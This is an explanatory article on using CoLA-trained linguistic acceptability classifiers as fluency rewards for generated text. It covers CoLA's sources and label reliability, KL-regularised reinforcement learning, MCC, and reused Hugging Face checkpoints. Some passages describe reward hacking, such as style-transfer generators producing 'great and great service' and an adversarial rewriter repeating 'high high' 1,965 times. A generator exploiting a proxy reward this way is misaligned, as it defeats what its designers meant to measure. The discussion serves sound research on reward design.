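# Linguistic acceptability classifiers as fluency rewards for generated text

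## Acceptability, fluency and rewards for generated text

A linguistic acceptability classifier estimates how likely speakers of a language are to judge a given sentence possible in that language. Most English classifiers learn from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of 10,657 sentences from the linguistics literature, each labeled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the corpus to test how much grammar neural networks can learn.

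Engineers have since used classifiers trained on CoLA to check automatically whether generated or rewritten text reads well. Such a classifier (a "scorer", for short) gives any string of words an acceptability score, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it assigns to the label "acceptable". *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with personality traits such as agreeableness in language models, counts a text as fluent if it scores 0.95 or more. But the labels record acceptability while the engineers want fluency, so the check's usefulness depends on how well acceptability stands in for fluency, especially once a text generator learns to raise the score.

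### Grammatical, acceptable, fluent

A sentence is grammatical with respect to a particular grammar if it follows that grammar's rules. It is acceptable if native speakers intuitively judge it to be a possible sentence of their language. Linguists cannot directly observe the grammar in a speaker's head, so they treat acceptability judgements as evidence about it.

The two properties usually occur together, and many writers use the words interchangeably. The best-known example of the difference is a sentence that Noam Chomsky published in the 1950s, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is well formed but makes no sense. Nothing is both colourless and green, and ideas do not sleep, yet the sentence obeys the rules of English. Its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", does not.

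Researchers disagree about whether sentences like Chomsky's are acceptable. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, cite his sentence as grammatical but unacceptable. *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments* (2023), which asked the language model GPT-3 for acceptability judgements, gave "The bone chewed the dog" as a good sentence in its instructions and "The bone dog the chewed" as a bad one. Part of the difficulty is that speakers' judgements also vary with how plausible the meaning is, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. Sentences can also be ungrammatical but acceptable, chiefly in poems and informal speech. Paul McCartney's line about "this ever-changing world in which we live in" has one "in" too many for the rules of English prepositions, but listeners accept it.

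Fluency is broader than acceptability. Kann and colleagues define it as being perceived as natural by a human addressee, and add that errors count to the degree that they matter to people. Fluency comes in degrees and applies to whole passages, so repetition or an awkward transition can make a text less fluent even when each sentence is fine on its own. It is still much narrower than general quality. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of how to make language models less toxic, had a second model rate fluency from 0 to 2 and explicitly told it to disregard relevance, coherence with the wider context and informativeness.

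A sentence can be acceptable and still be false, irrelevant or clumsy. "Paris is the capital of Spain" is acceptable but false. "The gardener planted roses in the garden", which CoLA labels acceptable, doesn't help someone who has asked how to reset a password. "The arrival of the train was an event whose occurrence was late" is acceptable but clumsy. CoLA labels "Maryann should leaving" unacceptable, but anyone can work out roughly what the writer meant. A perfect acceptability classifier would give the first three sentences high scores and the last a low one, even though the last might be the only one that gives its reader useful information.

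Human raters do not always separate form from content. Kann and colleagues used ratings of machine-shortened sentences, including "In Forster's A Passage to India is created." At least one rater gave this sentence the top mark for fluency and the bottom mark for content, and another did the reverse.

Before acceptability classifiers came into use, the common automatic stand-in for fluency was perplexity, and it remains common. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, that is, to a program that assigns probabilities to strings of words. For a sentence S of |S| words to which the model gives probability p(S),

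> perplexity(S) = exp( −(1/|S|) · ln p(S) )

A perplexity of 20 means that each word was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from twenty equally likely words. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

However, a sentence's predictability depends on more than whether it is well-formed. "He is a citizen of France" will usually have lower perplexity than "He is a citizen of Tuvalu" because France is mentioned more often. Hu and colleagues give a starker example, in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge". On their account, a string's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and whether the speaker then expresses it without error. People rarely talk about several moons, and here the rarity of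 the message lowers the probability more than the grammatical error does.

### What a reward does

Here, a generator is the language model whose outputs are scored. It takes a prompt or a source sentence x and produces a text y. A reward is a function that returns a number r(x, y) for the pair. In reinforcement learning, where the generator is called the "policy", training repeats three steps: the generator produces several outputs, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One can also use the scores to choose among outputs without changing the parameters. Training can use any function that returns a number, and it pushes the generator towards higher-scoring outputs whether or not the function measures what its designer intended.

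Designers usually add up several rewards. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a generator to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems would do worse on them. Their reward is a weighted sum of five terms: translation difficulty (weight 1.0), similarity in meaning to the original (0.8), an acceptability score from a CoLA-trained classifier (0.5), similarity in length (0.4) and a penalty for errors found by LanguageTool, a grammar checker (0.2). The difficulty, meaning and length terms compare the rewrite with the original, but the acceptability term scores only the rewrite. A rewrite unrelated to the original could therefore get the maximum acceptability score, so preserving content requires a separate content reward.

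The combination worked quite well in this case. An automatic measure of translation quality fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on the benchmark used for training, while grammatical errors per text fell from 3.45 in the original data to 1.36. LanguageTool counted the errors and was also one of the rewards, so the second figure overstates the improvement. Human raters, who were not part of the reward, found only a small change in grammaticality but a moderate drop in naturalness.

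### Why fluency gets a reward of its own

Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) found, in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, that rewarding a generator for style and meaning does not ensure fluent sentences. They trained a generator to turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, while keeping the subject matter. One reward was the probability that a style classifier gave to the target sentiment. The other was the probability that a second model could reconstruct the original sentence from the rewrite. Given a complaint about "really slow and lazy service", a generator trained on these two rewards alone may produce "really great and great service". This phrase earns high rewards because it is positive and still about service, even though it is clumsy and repetitive.

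Human ratings are consistent with the example. Three annotators with a linguistic background scored outputs from 1 to 5. The full system, which alternated reward training with ordinary training on sentence pairs, scored 4.31 for fluency and 4.11 for style. With the rewards alone, style rose to 4.29 but fluency fell to 3.73, and the share of outputs that scored 4 or 5 on style, content and fluency together fell from 54% to 43%. The full system limited this loss of fluency through ordinary training rather than a fluency reward, so the experiment shows that training on the rewards alone harms fluency but not which remedy works best.

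Other researchers use the reward to make generated text more fluent. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (2022) cites an earlier finding that measures of content preservation do not track human fluency scores, and therefore adds a separate fluency reward based on the probability a language model gives to each word. In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (2020), a system with a fluency reward and a direct reward for similarity of meaning reached a perplexity of 292 on restaurant reviews, compared with 392 for the base system, and preserved content about equally well. Human-written rewrites of the same reviews had a perplexity of 236.

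Acceptability classifiers can also supply the fluency reward. *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (2024) uses separate reward models for style, meaning and fluency, and its fluency model is a classifier trained on CoLA. Fluency can instead be a pass-fail requirement. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an edit as human-like only if it passes separate tests of similarity, fluency and conformity. For the fluency test, the researchers trained a classifier to detect a loss of fluency. Once an edit passes, extra fluency earns no further reward, unlike when fluency is one term in a summed reward.

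### Staying close to the base model

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if expected reward is the only objective, the optimal generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Since the acceptability score ignores the prompt, a generator trained to the optimum on that score alone would answer every prompt with the same highly acceptable sentence. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent this collapse to very few outputs. In practice, researchers see milder versions of it, in which fluency and diversity fall.

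The usual remedy is to charge the generator for moving away from the base model, which is the generator before optimisation. The task becomes to find the distribution p that maximises

> E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p₀ )

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the optimised generator produces output y for prompt x, and p₀(y|x) is the base model's probability for the same output. E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward, the average over outputs drawn from p. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all outputs y of p(y|x) · ln( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The second term is the KL penalty, and the positive number β sets how strongly it penalises departure from the base model.

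This problem has an exact solution:

> p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all outputs y, and it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. So p*(y|x) is proportional to p₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), which is the output's old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this by rearranging terms. For any candidate p, the objective equals β · ln Z(x) − β · KL( p ‖ p* ). The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists knew it well before researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

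Suppose the base model has only two possible replies to a question: a relevant one with probability 0.9 and an acceptability score of 0.80, and an irrelevant one with probability 0.1 and a score of 0.98. With β = 1, the probability of the irrelevant reply rises to about 12%. With β = 0.05, it rises to about 80%. If the two scores were equal, the odds would stay at nine to one for any β. Under a pure acceptability reward, relevance comes only from the base model's probabilities, and a small enough β lets a slightly higher acceptability score outweigh them.

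The base model also supplies fluency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a prior over reasonable responses, and adds a statistical reason for staying close to it: the reward model was trained on text from that region and is more reliable there. A separate fluency reward is presumably still useful alongside the KL penalty because the penalty applies equally to wanted and unwanted departures from the base model. Allowing a large change of style means lowering β, which weakens the protection of everything else, and a fluency reward can restore some of that protection. Real training algorithms only approximate the ideal p*.

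### Choosing, steering and hacking

Best-of-n and steering both use the reward without retraining the generator. Best-of-n draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Steering applies the reward during generation, for instance by favouring partial texts that look likely to end with a high score. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, treat both as ways of sampling approximately from the distribution p* above, using more computation for each output.

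Pushing too hard on one property can ruin a text during generation, just as it can during training. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) steered a model's word choices towards the style of a given corpus. With *Don Quixote* as the corpus, perplexity under the base model was 43.4 without steering and improved to 21.1 at a strength of 0.1, but it exceeded 1,500 at 0.8. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) reports perplexity above 88,000 when its mechanism for making text more original ran without fluency controls. Original writing should raise perplexity somewhat, but a perplexity of 88,000 is equivalent to drawing each word uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 88,000.

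Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what its designers wanted it to measure. The phrase "great and great service" is a small example. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is always a proxy, and that a generator optimised against it can exploit its errors. This can still occur when the reward includes an acceptability term. Zogaj and colleagues preferred the checkpoint at step 2,000, but when they continued training to step 3,500, the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in the rewrites.

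## What the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability labels and what it leaves out

A scorer can only learn to penalise the kinds of error that appear in its training sentences. Warstadt and colleagues took CoLA's sentences from 23 linguistics publications, and 70.5% of the sentences are labelled "acceptable". Ordinary text would have been a poor source of unacceptable sentences because native speakers seldom produce them. Linguists invent them, usually to show where a rule of grammar stops applying, and mark them with an asterisk.

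### Where the sentences and labels come from

The corpus's largest source is an undergraduate syntax textbook by Kim and Sells, with 1,965 sentences. Beth Levin's reference work on the behaviour of English verbs supplied 1,459, and John Ross's 1967 dissertation on which parts of a sentence a question can ask about supplied 1,029. Six syntax textbooks make up half of the corpus. Most of the other sources are research articles on single topics such as comparatives or the passive, but these articles supply less than a fifth of the sentences.

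The labels are the original authors' judgements wherever possible. Linguists sometimes use extra marks for sentences that fall between acceptable and unacceptable. Warstadt and colleagues dropped examples marked "?" or "#" and counted those marked "??" or "*?" as unacceptable, which affected fewer than 3% of cases. Where a book printed two versions of a sentence in one line, they split the line into two examples, so "Betsy buttered (*at) the toast" became an acceptable sentence without "at" and an unacceptable one with it. Many unacceptable sentences in CoLA are similarly short and wrong for a single identifiable reason.

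They also edited some sentences by hand. They replaced words outside the 100,000 most frequent in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English text, so "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily". They also extended fragments into full sentences, changing "The Bill's book", which is unacceptable because of the extra "the", to "The Bill's book has a red cover".

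Seventeen of the sources supply 8,551 sentences for training a classifier, 527 for tuning it (the development set) and 530 for testing it. The other six supply 516 development and 533 test sentences but none for training. A classifier's results on these "out-of-domain" sentences show whether it has learned something general about English or only patterns specific to the sources it was trained on.

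The corpus covers grammar unevenly. More than 40% of the development sentences involve the different ways a verb can arrange its participants, as in the passive, because several sources are about that topic. Errors in the form of a word, such as a wrong verb ending, account for only about 6% of the corpus. A scorer is therefore trained on relatively few examples of a kind of mistake that any reader would notice.

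### What counts as unacceptable

Any acceptable example could go into the corpus, but Warstadt and colleagues removed four kinds of unacceptable example. Their own illustrations show where they drew the line:

| Kind of problem | Example | What is wrong | In CoLA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological | Maryann should leaving. | Wrong form of the verb | Yes |
| Syntactic | What did Bill buy potatoes and? | A question cannot ask about one half of a pair joined by "and" | Yes |
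| Semantic | Kim persuaded it to rain. | "Persuade" needs someone who can be persuaded | Yes |
| Pragmatic anomaly | Bill fell off the ladder in an hour. | Makes sense only in a very odd situation | No |
| Unavailable meaning | He loves John. | Cannot mean that John loves himself | No |
| Prescriptive rule | Prepositions are good to end sentences with. | Breaks a rule that schools teach | No |
| Nonce word | This train is arrivable. | "Arrivable" is not an English word | No |

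The corpus excludes pragmatic anomalies because recognising them takes knowledge of the world rather than of grammar. It also excludes sentences that are unacceptable only on a particular reading. "He loves John" is acceptable if "he" and "John" are two people but not if they are the same person, and there is no simple way to make a classifier consider only the second reading. Violations of rules learned at school are left out because linguists do not count those rules as part of a native speaker's grammatical knowledge. Nonce words are left out because the language models common at the time worked from a fixed list of words and could not have judged a word missing from it.

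CoLA's labels reflect meaning as well as syntax. "Kim persuaded it to rain" has the same structure as "Kim persuaded Bill to leave" but is unacceptable because of what "persuade" means. "Usually, any lion is majestic", from an article on the meaning of "any", is also labeled unacceptable. Warstadt and colleagues explicitly count it as a violation when a verb that needs a living participant gets a lifeless one. By that standard, Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would seem unacceptable. CoLA includes semantic violations but excludes pragmatic anomalies. The boundary between the two is hard to draw, and a classifier has to infer it from examples.

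CoLA has no labeled examples of the kinds of sentences it excludes, so a scorer's ratings of them depend on whatever else it has learned. CoLA therefore gives no reason to expect either a high or a low score for generated text that contains an invented word or describes an hour-long fall.

### What follows for a reward

CoLA labels each sentence on its own, so its labels don't reflect truth, relevance or fit with the previous sentence. In the passage "Anna has never been to Rome. She came back from Rome on Tuesday," each sentence is acceptable, but the two contradict each other, and CoLA's labels don't capture that. They also don't show whether a pronoun refers to anyone.

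Generators also produce text that is not in full sentences. "At six" is a natural reply to "When does the shop close?", but CoLA's compilers turned fragments into full sentences, so a classifier trained on the corpus has few examples from which to learn that fragments can be acceptable. The same is true of headings and list items. A reward built on CoLA may well push a generator towards full sentences where a reader would prefer a fragment.

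*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews a series of rating experiments and reports that acceptability comes in degrees, and that people's ratings are closer together when they read a sentence within a text than when they read it alone. Readers of generated text nearly always have context, so CoLA's yes/no labels for isolated sentences may exaggerate differences that would hardly bother them.

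Warstadt and colleagues knew the argument that acceptability is a matter of degree, but they considered yes/no labels sufficient because linguists generally design their examples to be clearly good or clearly bad. Such labels are reasonable for testing how much grammar a network has learned. But when a classifier trained on them is used as a reward, a score of 0.7 is its confidence that the sentence is acceptable, not a measurement of how acceptable the sentence is, because the training labels did not include degrees of acceptability.

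### How far other speakers agree with the labels

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, to judge 200 CoLA sentences as acceptable or not. On average, a student agreed with 86.1% of the labels and had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.697 with them. MCC measures agreement between two yes/no labellings and is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. It is more informative than percentage agreement here because someone who answered "acceptable" every time would agree with about 70% of the labels but have an MCC of 0.

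The students' majority vote contradicted 13% of the labels. Of those 13 percentage points, Warstadt and colleagues attribute about two to errors in converting scanned pages to text, which can garble a sentence or lose its asterisk. They attribute the other eleven to missing context or to real differences between the original author's dialect and the student's. However, the paper's results table gives 87% agreement for in-domain sentences and 91% for out-of-domain ones, which would put the overall disagreement nearer 11%.

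The students agreed with their own majority 93% of the time. Each student's vote counts towards the majority, which inflates this figure somewhat, but the students still seem to have shared judgements that the published labels do not reflect. They were also trained linguists, and ordinary readers might disagree with the labels more often.

Acceptability judgments can depend heavily on dialect. "The lawn needs mowed" is normal in a regional variety of American English. In an experiment in *What do we learn when we adapt to reading regional constructions?*, participants rated it far below "The lawn needs to be mowed" and only slightly above "The lawn needs mow", which is wrong in both that variety and standard English. Reading examples of the construction beforehand made no difference to the ratings. A scorer trained on labels that follow one author's dialect would learn to penalise sentences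 that are normal in other dialects.

### The dispute over linguists' judgements

Disagreement over CoLA's labels is part of an older argument about whether linguists' own judgements are good evidence. Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, object that the typical judgement comes from the linguist writing the paper, perhaps after an informal poll of colleagues, and concerns a single sentence or pair. A contrast between two sentences may therefore come from their particular words rather than their structure. Researchers also tend to discount judgements that go against their theory, and colleagues who know the theory or want to please may give the judgements it predicts. A longer companion paper, *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research* (2010), adds that the examples someone has just read can sway their next judgement.

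Their main example is the claim that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?". Several theories explain this contrast or build on it, but experiments with ordinary speakers did not find it. They say another questionable judgement comes from Gibson's own doctoral thesis.

In a reply to Gibson and Fedorenko, the linguists Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff accepted that judgements are open to bias but argued that experiments can go wrong too. The experiment had compared "what who carried" with "what who carried when", but not with "what who carried last week", which Culicover and Jackendoff found worse than either. They thought that requiring statistical tests of every judgement would cripple the field, especially the study of languages whose speakers are hard to reach.

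Large replications mostly supported the linguists' judgements. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 relevant data points from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax* on 440 people without linguistic training, and at least 98% replicated. This result is directly relevant to CoLA, which takes 948 sentences from the same book. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, tested 150 contrasts drawn at random from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* on 936 people. About 95% of the results agreed with the published judgements, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.6 points.

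Linzen and Oseki (2018) point out that a random sample includes many judgements that nobody would dispute. A textbook might print "the bear snuffleds" just to illustrate the English past tense, and an example like this will replicate whether or not the contested ones do. The objection matters if the question is whether a delicate syntactic theory rests on sound evidence. It matters less for a reward, where the easy cases count as much as the hard ones, and perhaps more.

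The bigger difficulty for CoLA is that the 95% figure describes pairs of sentences, whereas CoLA's labels and a scorer's outputs apply to single sentences. Participants chose the better of two closely matched sentences, or rated both, and the published judgement passed if the expected sentence did better, even if both sounded bad. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a set of Romanian sentence pairs, lists among its limitations that forced choices establish which sentence people prefer but do not directly measure whether either is acceptable.

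Sprouse and colleagues ran one analysis of single sentences, looking for the cut-off in average rating that best separated 285 sentences into those published with and without an asterisk. Even the best cut-off misclassified 27 or 28 of them, or nearly 10%. Linguists had published most of these as acceptable, but participants rated them low. Sprouse and colleagues caution that this may overstate the disagreement, because some linguists use the asterisk more strictly than others. It may also understate the disagreement, because they chose the cut-off to make it as small as possible.

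In *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, Juzek and Häussler (2020) sampled 100 unpaired sentences from the same journal and years, 50 with an asterisk and 50 without, and analysed ratings from 111 people on a seven-point scale. Twenty of the sentences had an average on the wrong side of the midpoint, or fifteen after an adjustment for differences in how people used the scale. The averages rose almost in a straight line from the worst sentence to the best, with many in the middle, rather than forming a good group and a bad group.

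These single-sentence results are the better guide for a reward. Two outputs from a generator usually differ in many ways at once, so comparing their scores is more like comparing unrelated sentences than judging a linguist's matched pair. CoLA's labels are probably more reliable than the journal figures suggest, because half of the corpus comes from textbooks, whose examples tend to be clearer than those in research articles. Still, CoLA's own check implies that the labels from a classifier that reproduced every one of them would differ from a panel's judgments on roughly one sentence in eight.

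### Errors that linguists invent and errors that generators make

Even perfectly reliable labels would cover only the mistakes that interest linguists. Few generators would produce "What did Bill buy potatoes and?", but many produce repetitive text, sentences that break off in the middle, or fluent nonsense. The Russian corpus *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022) allows a comparison between the two kinds of mistake. It has 9,837 sentences collected by hand, mainly from linguistics publications but also from school grammar exams, and 3,608 generated by nine translation and paraphrasing models.

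Three to five native speakers recruited online judged each generated sentence. Their instructions were to look for anything that "one would not say or write", such as nonsensical repetition or clashes of meaning. Thirty students of language and linguistics then checked the rejected sentences and sorted the errors into types. About 35% of the generated sentences received a final label of unacceptable.

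| Type of error | Share of unacceptable sentences, hand-collected | Share of unacceptable sentences, generated |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 53.3% | 40.8% |
| Semantics | 40.2% | 11.9% |
| Morphology | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Hallucination | none | about 37.5% |

"Hallucination" here covers nonsense, pointless repetition and incomplete translation as well as invented facts. One generated sentence means "Messaging her is only possible by a pawn", and another means "For this program two programs were conducted". The syntax category includes a sentence that stops short, "More than 30 scientists defended their PhD theses under the supervision of", and the morphology category includes a report that airlines may now use a service called "onechuckle". CoLA's compilers removed invented words, among other things.

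More than a third of the unacceptable generated sentences therefore have a kind of fault that is absent from the hand-collected ones. CoLA has a similar gap because it also consists of linguists' examples. A CoLA-trained scorer may still give some of these sentences low scores, but it would have to generalize from other kinds of fault.

Some evidence supports the analogy. Mikhailov and colleagues trained a multilingual model on CoLA alone and tested it on the generated Russian sentences, where it reached an MCC of 0.44. The same model trained on the Russian linguists' examples did no better. Neither version was trained on generated sentences, which RuCoLA reserves for development and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how much such training would help. Human judges reached 0.67 on the generated sentences and only 0.57 on the hand-collected ones. People seem to spot machine errors more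 easily than the errors in linguists' examples, which suggests that a classifier could do considerably better on the generated sentences.

RuCoLA's labels have a limit in common with CoLA's. The raters judged each sentence by itself, so a fluent mistranslation would pass.

### Corpora in other languages

Several other languages now have acceptability corpora. The Italian one, ItaCoLA, is close to CoLA in size, with 9,700 sentences, but 85.4% of them are acceptable. The largest multilingual collection, MELA, has about 46,000 judgements in ten languages, according to *M-GATE* (2026). *M-GATE* tests models in 30 languages, including Fijian and Kinyarwanda.

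Acceptability corpora differ in what they count as an error. *ltzGLUE* (2026) automatically makes unacceptable Luxembourgish sentences from dictionary examples by changing the form of a verb or adjective, deleting two or three random words, or putting in a rare spelling. A scorer trained on these would learn to penalise misspellings, which are not one of CoLA's categories. *DaLA* (2025), a Danish corpus, bases its errors on real-world ones.

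*QFrCoLA* (2025), a corpus of Quebec French, departs furthest from CoLA. Its sentences come from the Académie française and an advice service run by Quebec's French-language office, and its labels record whether a sentence follows the official norm. CoLA's compilers deliberately removed sentences that only break rules of this kind. If a scorer trained on QFrCoLA supplied the reward, a generator would learn to write as the language authorities recommend, whether or not people in Quebec talk that way.

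## Training an acceptability classifier and testing it before use

Engineers usually build a scorer from an existing language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. These models are encoders, which turn a sentence into numbers that another program can use, and they were first trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of English text. In the last step, engineers use CoLA to train the model to sort sentences into "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

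### From a sentence to a score

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and adds a marker at the start. The encoder then produces a list of numbers for every token (768 of them in the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa), and each list depends on the whole sentence. A small output layer takes the list for the start marker and computes two numbers from it, called logits, one for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

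> score = exp(z₁) / ( exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) )

Here z₁ is the logit for "acceptable" and z₀ the logit for "unacceptable". Suppose the classifier gives "Many evidence was provided", which CoLA labels unacceptable, the logits z₀ = 1.2 and z₁ = −0.3. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(−0.3) is 0.74, so the acceptability score is 0.74 / 4.06, or about 0.18. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 11.2 and 9.7 would give the same score.

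Training changes the output layer, and normally the encoder as well, to reduce the average cross-entropy loss. For one sentence, this loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct label. In the example the correct label has probability 0.82, so the loss is about 0.20. If CoLA had labelled the sentence acceptable, the loss would have been about 1.7. A confident mistake contributes a lot to the change, while a sentence whose correct label already gets probability 0.99 contributes almost nothing.

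Training an acceptability classifier takes little computation. TextAttack, a software library for testing language models with deliberately altered inputs, trained one of the most widely reused scorers in batches of 32 sentences at a learning rate of 0.00002. Training ran for five passes through the data, and accuracy was highest after the first. One pass through CoLA's 8,551 training sentences takes only 268 updates to the model's weights.

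### Why accuracy misleads

A program that answers "acceptable" every time is right on about 70% of CoLA, yet its MCC is 0, and as a reward it would be useless because it gives every text the same score. To work out an MCC, call the acceptable sentences that a classifier passes TP and those it rejects FN, and call the unacceptable sentences that it passes FP and those it rejects TN. Then

> MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √( (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) )

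Here are four imaginary classifiers, each tested on 70 acceptable and 30 unacceptable sentences:

| Classifier | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "acceptable" | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| A | 68 | 2 | 26 | 4 | 72% | 0.20 |
| B | 65 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 85% | 0.63 |
| C | 69 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 85% | 0.63 |

For classifier B the top of the fraction is 65 × 20 − 10 × 5 = 1,250. The bottom is the square root of 75 × 70 × 30 × 25, which is about 1,984, and the result is 0.63. (For the first classifier the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.)

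MCC reveals the weakness of classifier A, which beats the trivial program on accuracy but catches only four of the 30 unacceptable sentences. B and C have the same accuracy and the same MCC to two decimal places, but C passes nearly half of the unacceptable sentences, while B passes a third. This difference matters for a reward because training will tend to push the generator toward whatever bad text the scorer passes. Anyone choosing a scorer should therefore check the share of unacceptable sentences it passes as well as its MCC.

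### How well classifiers have done on CoLA

Warstadt and colleagues trained their classifiers in 2018, before BERT was released. Their encoder was an LSTM, a kind of network that processes words in sequence. They first trained it to tell real sentences in the British National Corpus from fakes, some written by a language model and some made by shuffling the words in real sentences. Then they froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on top of it with CoLA's labels. The best version reached 77.2% accuracy and an MCC of 0.341 on sentences from the publications used in training, and 73.2% and 0.281 on sentences from other publications.

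Those figures are only a few points of accuracy above the trivial program, but Warstadt and colleagues handicapped the encoders by limiting them to between 100 and 200 million words of text. They chose that limit, which is within about ten times what a child hears while learning to speak, to compare networks with human learners, so engineers who build rewards have no reason to adopt it.

Warstadt and colleagues also varied the number of CoLA training sentences, from 100 up to the full 8,551. Performance kept rising with more data, but the classifiers could learn much of what CoLA taught them from about 300 sentences. Warstadt and colleagues took this to mean that CoLA mainly teaches a classifier to use grammatical knowledge the encoder already has. If that holds for newer encoders, a scorer's response to kinds of error that CoLA leaves out, such as invented words, depends largely on the encoder.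 Two scorers trained on identical labels could then score the same faulty output quite differently.

Performance also varied by sentence type. Simple sentences were easier than average, while sentences with a wrong word form, a clash of meaning, or an extra or missing word were among the hardest. These errors are close to the ones a fluency reward most needs to catch. The finding concerns the 2018 models, and newer ones may do better.

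Later encoders have done far better overall. HyperAI's leaderboard *Linguistic Acceptability On Cola*, which collects results from published papers, lists a BERT classifier at 88.2% accuracy and an MCC of 0.726, and a RoBERTa classifier at 87.3% and 0.695. Both used additional features computed from attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other token. The linguistics students who checked CoLA's labels had an average MCC of 0.697, and their majority vote reached 0.713. Their check was small, so the comparison is rough, but the best encoders seem to agree with CoLA about as well as a trained linguist does. Since the students disputed some of the labels, part of any further gain would probably come from predicting how particular authors judge sentences, which would not make the classifier a better reward.

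### Two checkpoints that others reuse

Many researchers download a checkpoint, a file of trained parameters, from the model-sharing website Hugging Face instead of training their own scorer. Two checkpoints are used repeatedly as fluency measures and rewards: TextAttack's version of RoBERTa-base, and the RoBERTa-large classifier that Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) trained in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* to evaluate systems that rewrite text in another style.

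Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 papers on style transfer and found that only ten measured fluency, nine of them by perplexity. They objected that perplexity has no upper limit and that unnatural sentences made of common words can score low. They tested their replacement, an acceptability classifier, on human-written reference sentences. It judged 89.7% of those in a dataset of formal and informal English acceptable.

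This kind of check doesn't test whether the classifier rejects unacceptable text, since a classifier that passed everything would score 100%. There is some evidence that it does, as it passed only 52.5% and 53.7% of the outputs of two earlier systems on the same dataset, rejecting nearly half of that machine-written text.

The model cards, the short descriptions published with each checkpoint, leave out much of what a user needs. TextAttack's card has the training settings and the accuracy but not the order of the labels. For the larger model, the Hugging Face user who converted it to a common file format wrote the card, cointegrated's *roberta-large-cola-krishna2020*. It covers the model's origin and intended use, with no accuracy, input length or label order. The missing label order has to come from other people's code:

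| | TextAttack's RoBERTa-base | Krishna and colleagues' RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the card | 85.0% | None |
| Input length on the card | 128 tokens in training | None |
| Output 0 | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Output 1 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The 85.0% accuracy corresponds to 887 correct answers out of 1,043, the combined size of CoLA's two development sets. Because it pools familiar and unfamiliar sources, it doesn't show whether accuracy drops on the unfamiliar ones. It is also slightly inflated, because TextAttack used the same sentences to pick the best of the five training passes. The model card doesn't include MCC.

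TextAttack's RoBERTa and Krishna and colleagues' classifier number their labels in opposite ways. tau-eval's *Source code for tau_eval.metrics.cola*, part of a toolkit for evaluating text, uses output 1 of TextAttack's RoBERTa as the acceptability score. TextAttack's grammaticality check also treats label 1 as a valid sentence, though its default model is a BERT version. The code that Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021) released with *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* reverses the output of Krishna and colleagues' classifier because, according to a comment in the code, label 0 means acceptable.

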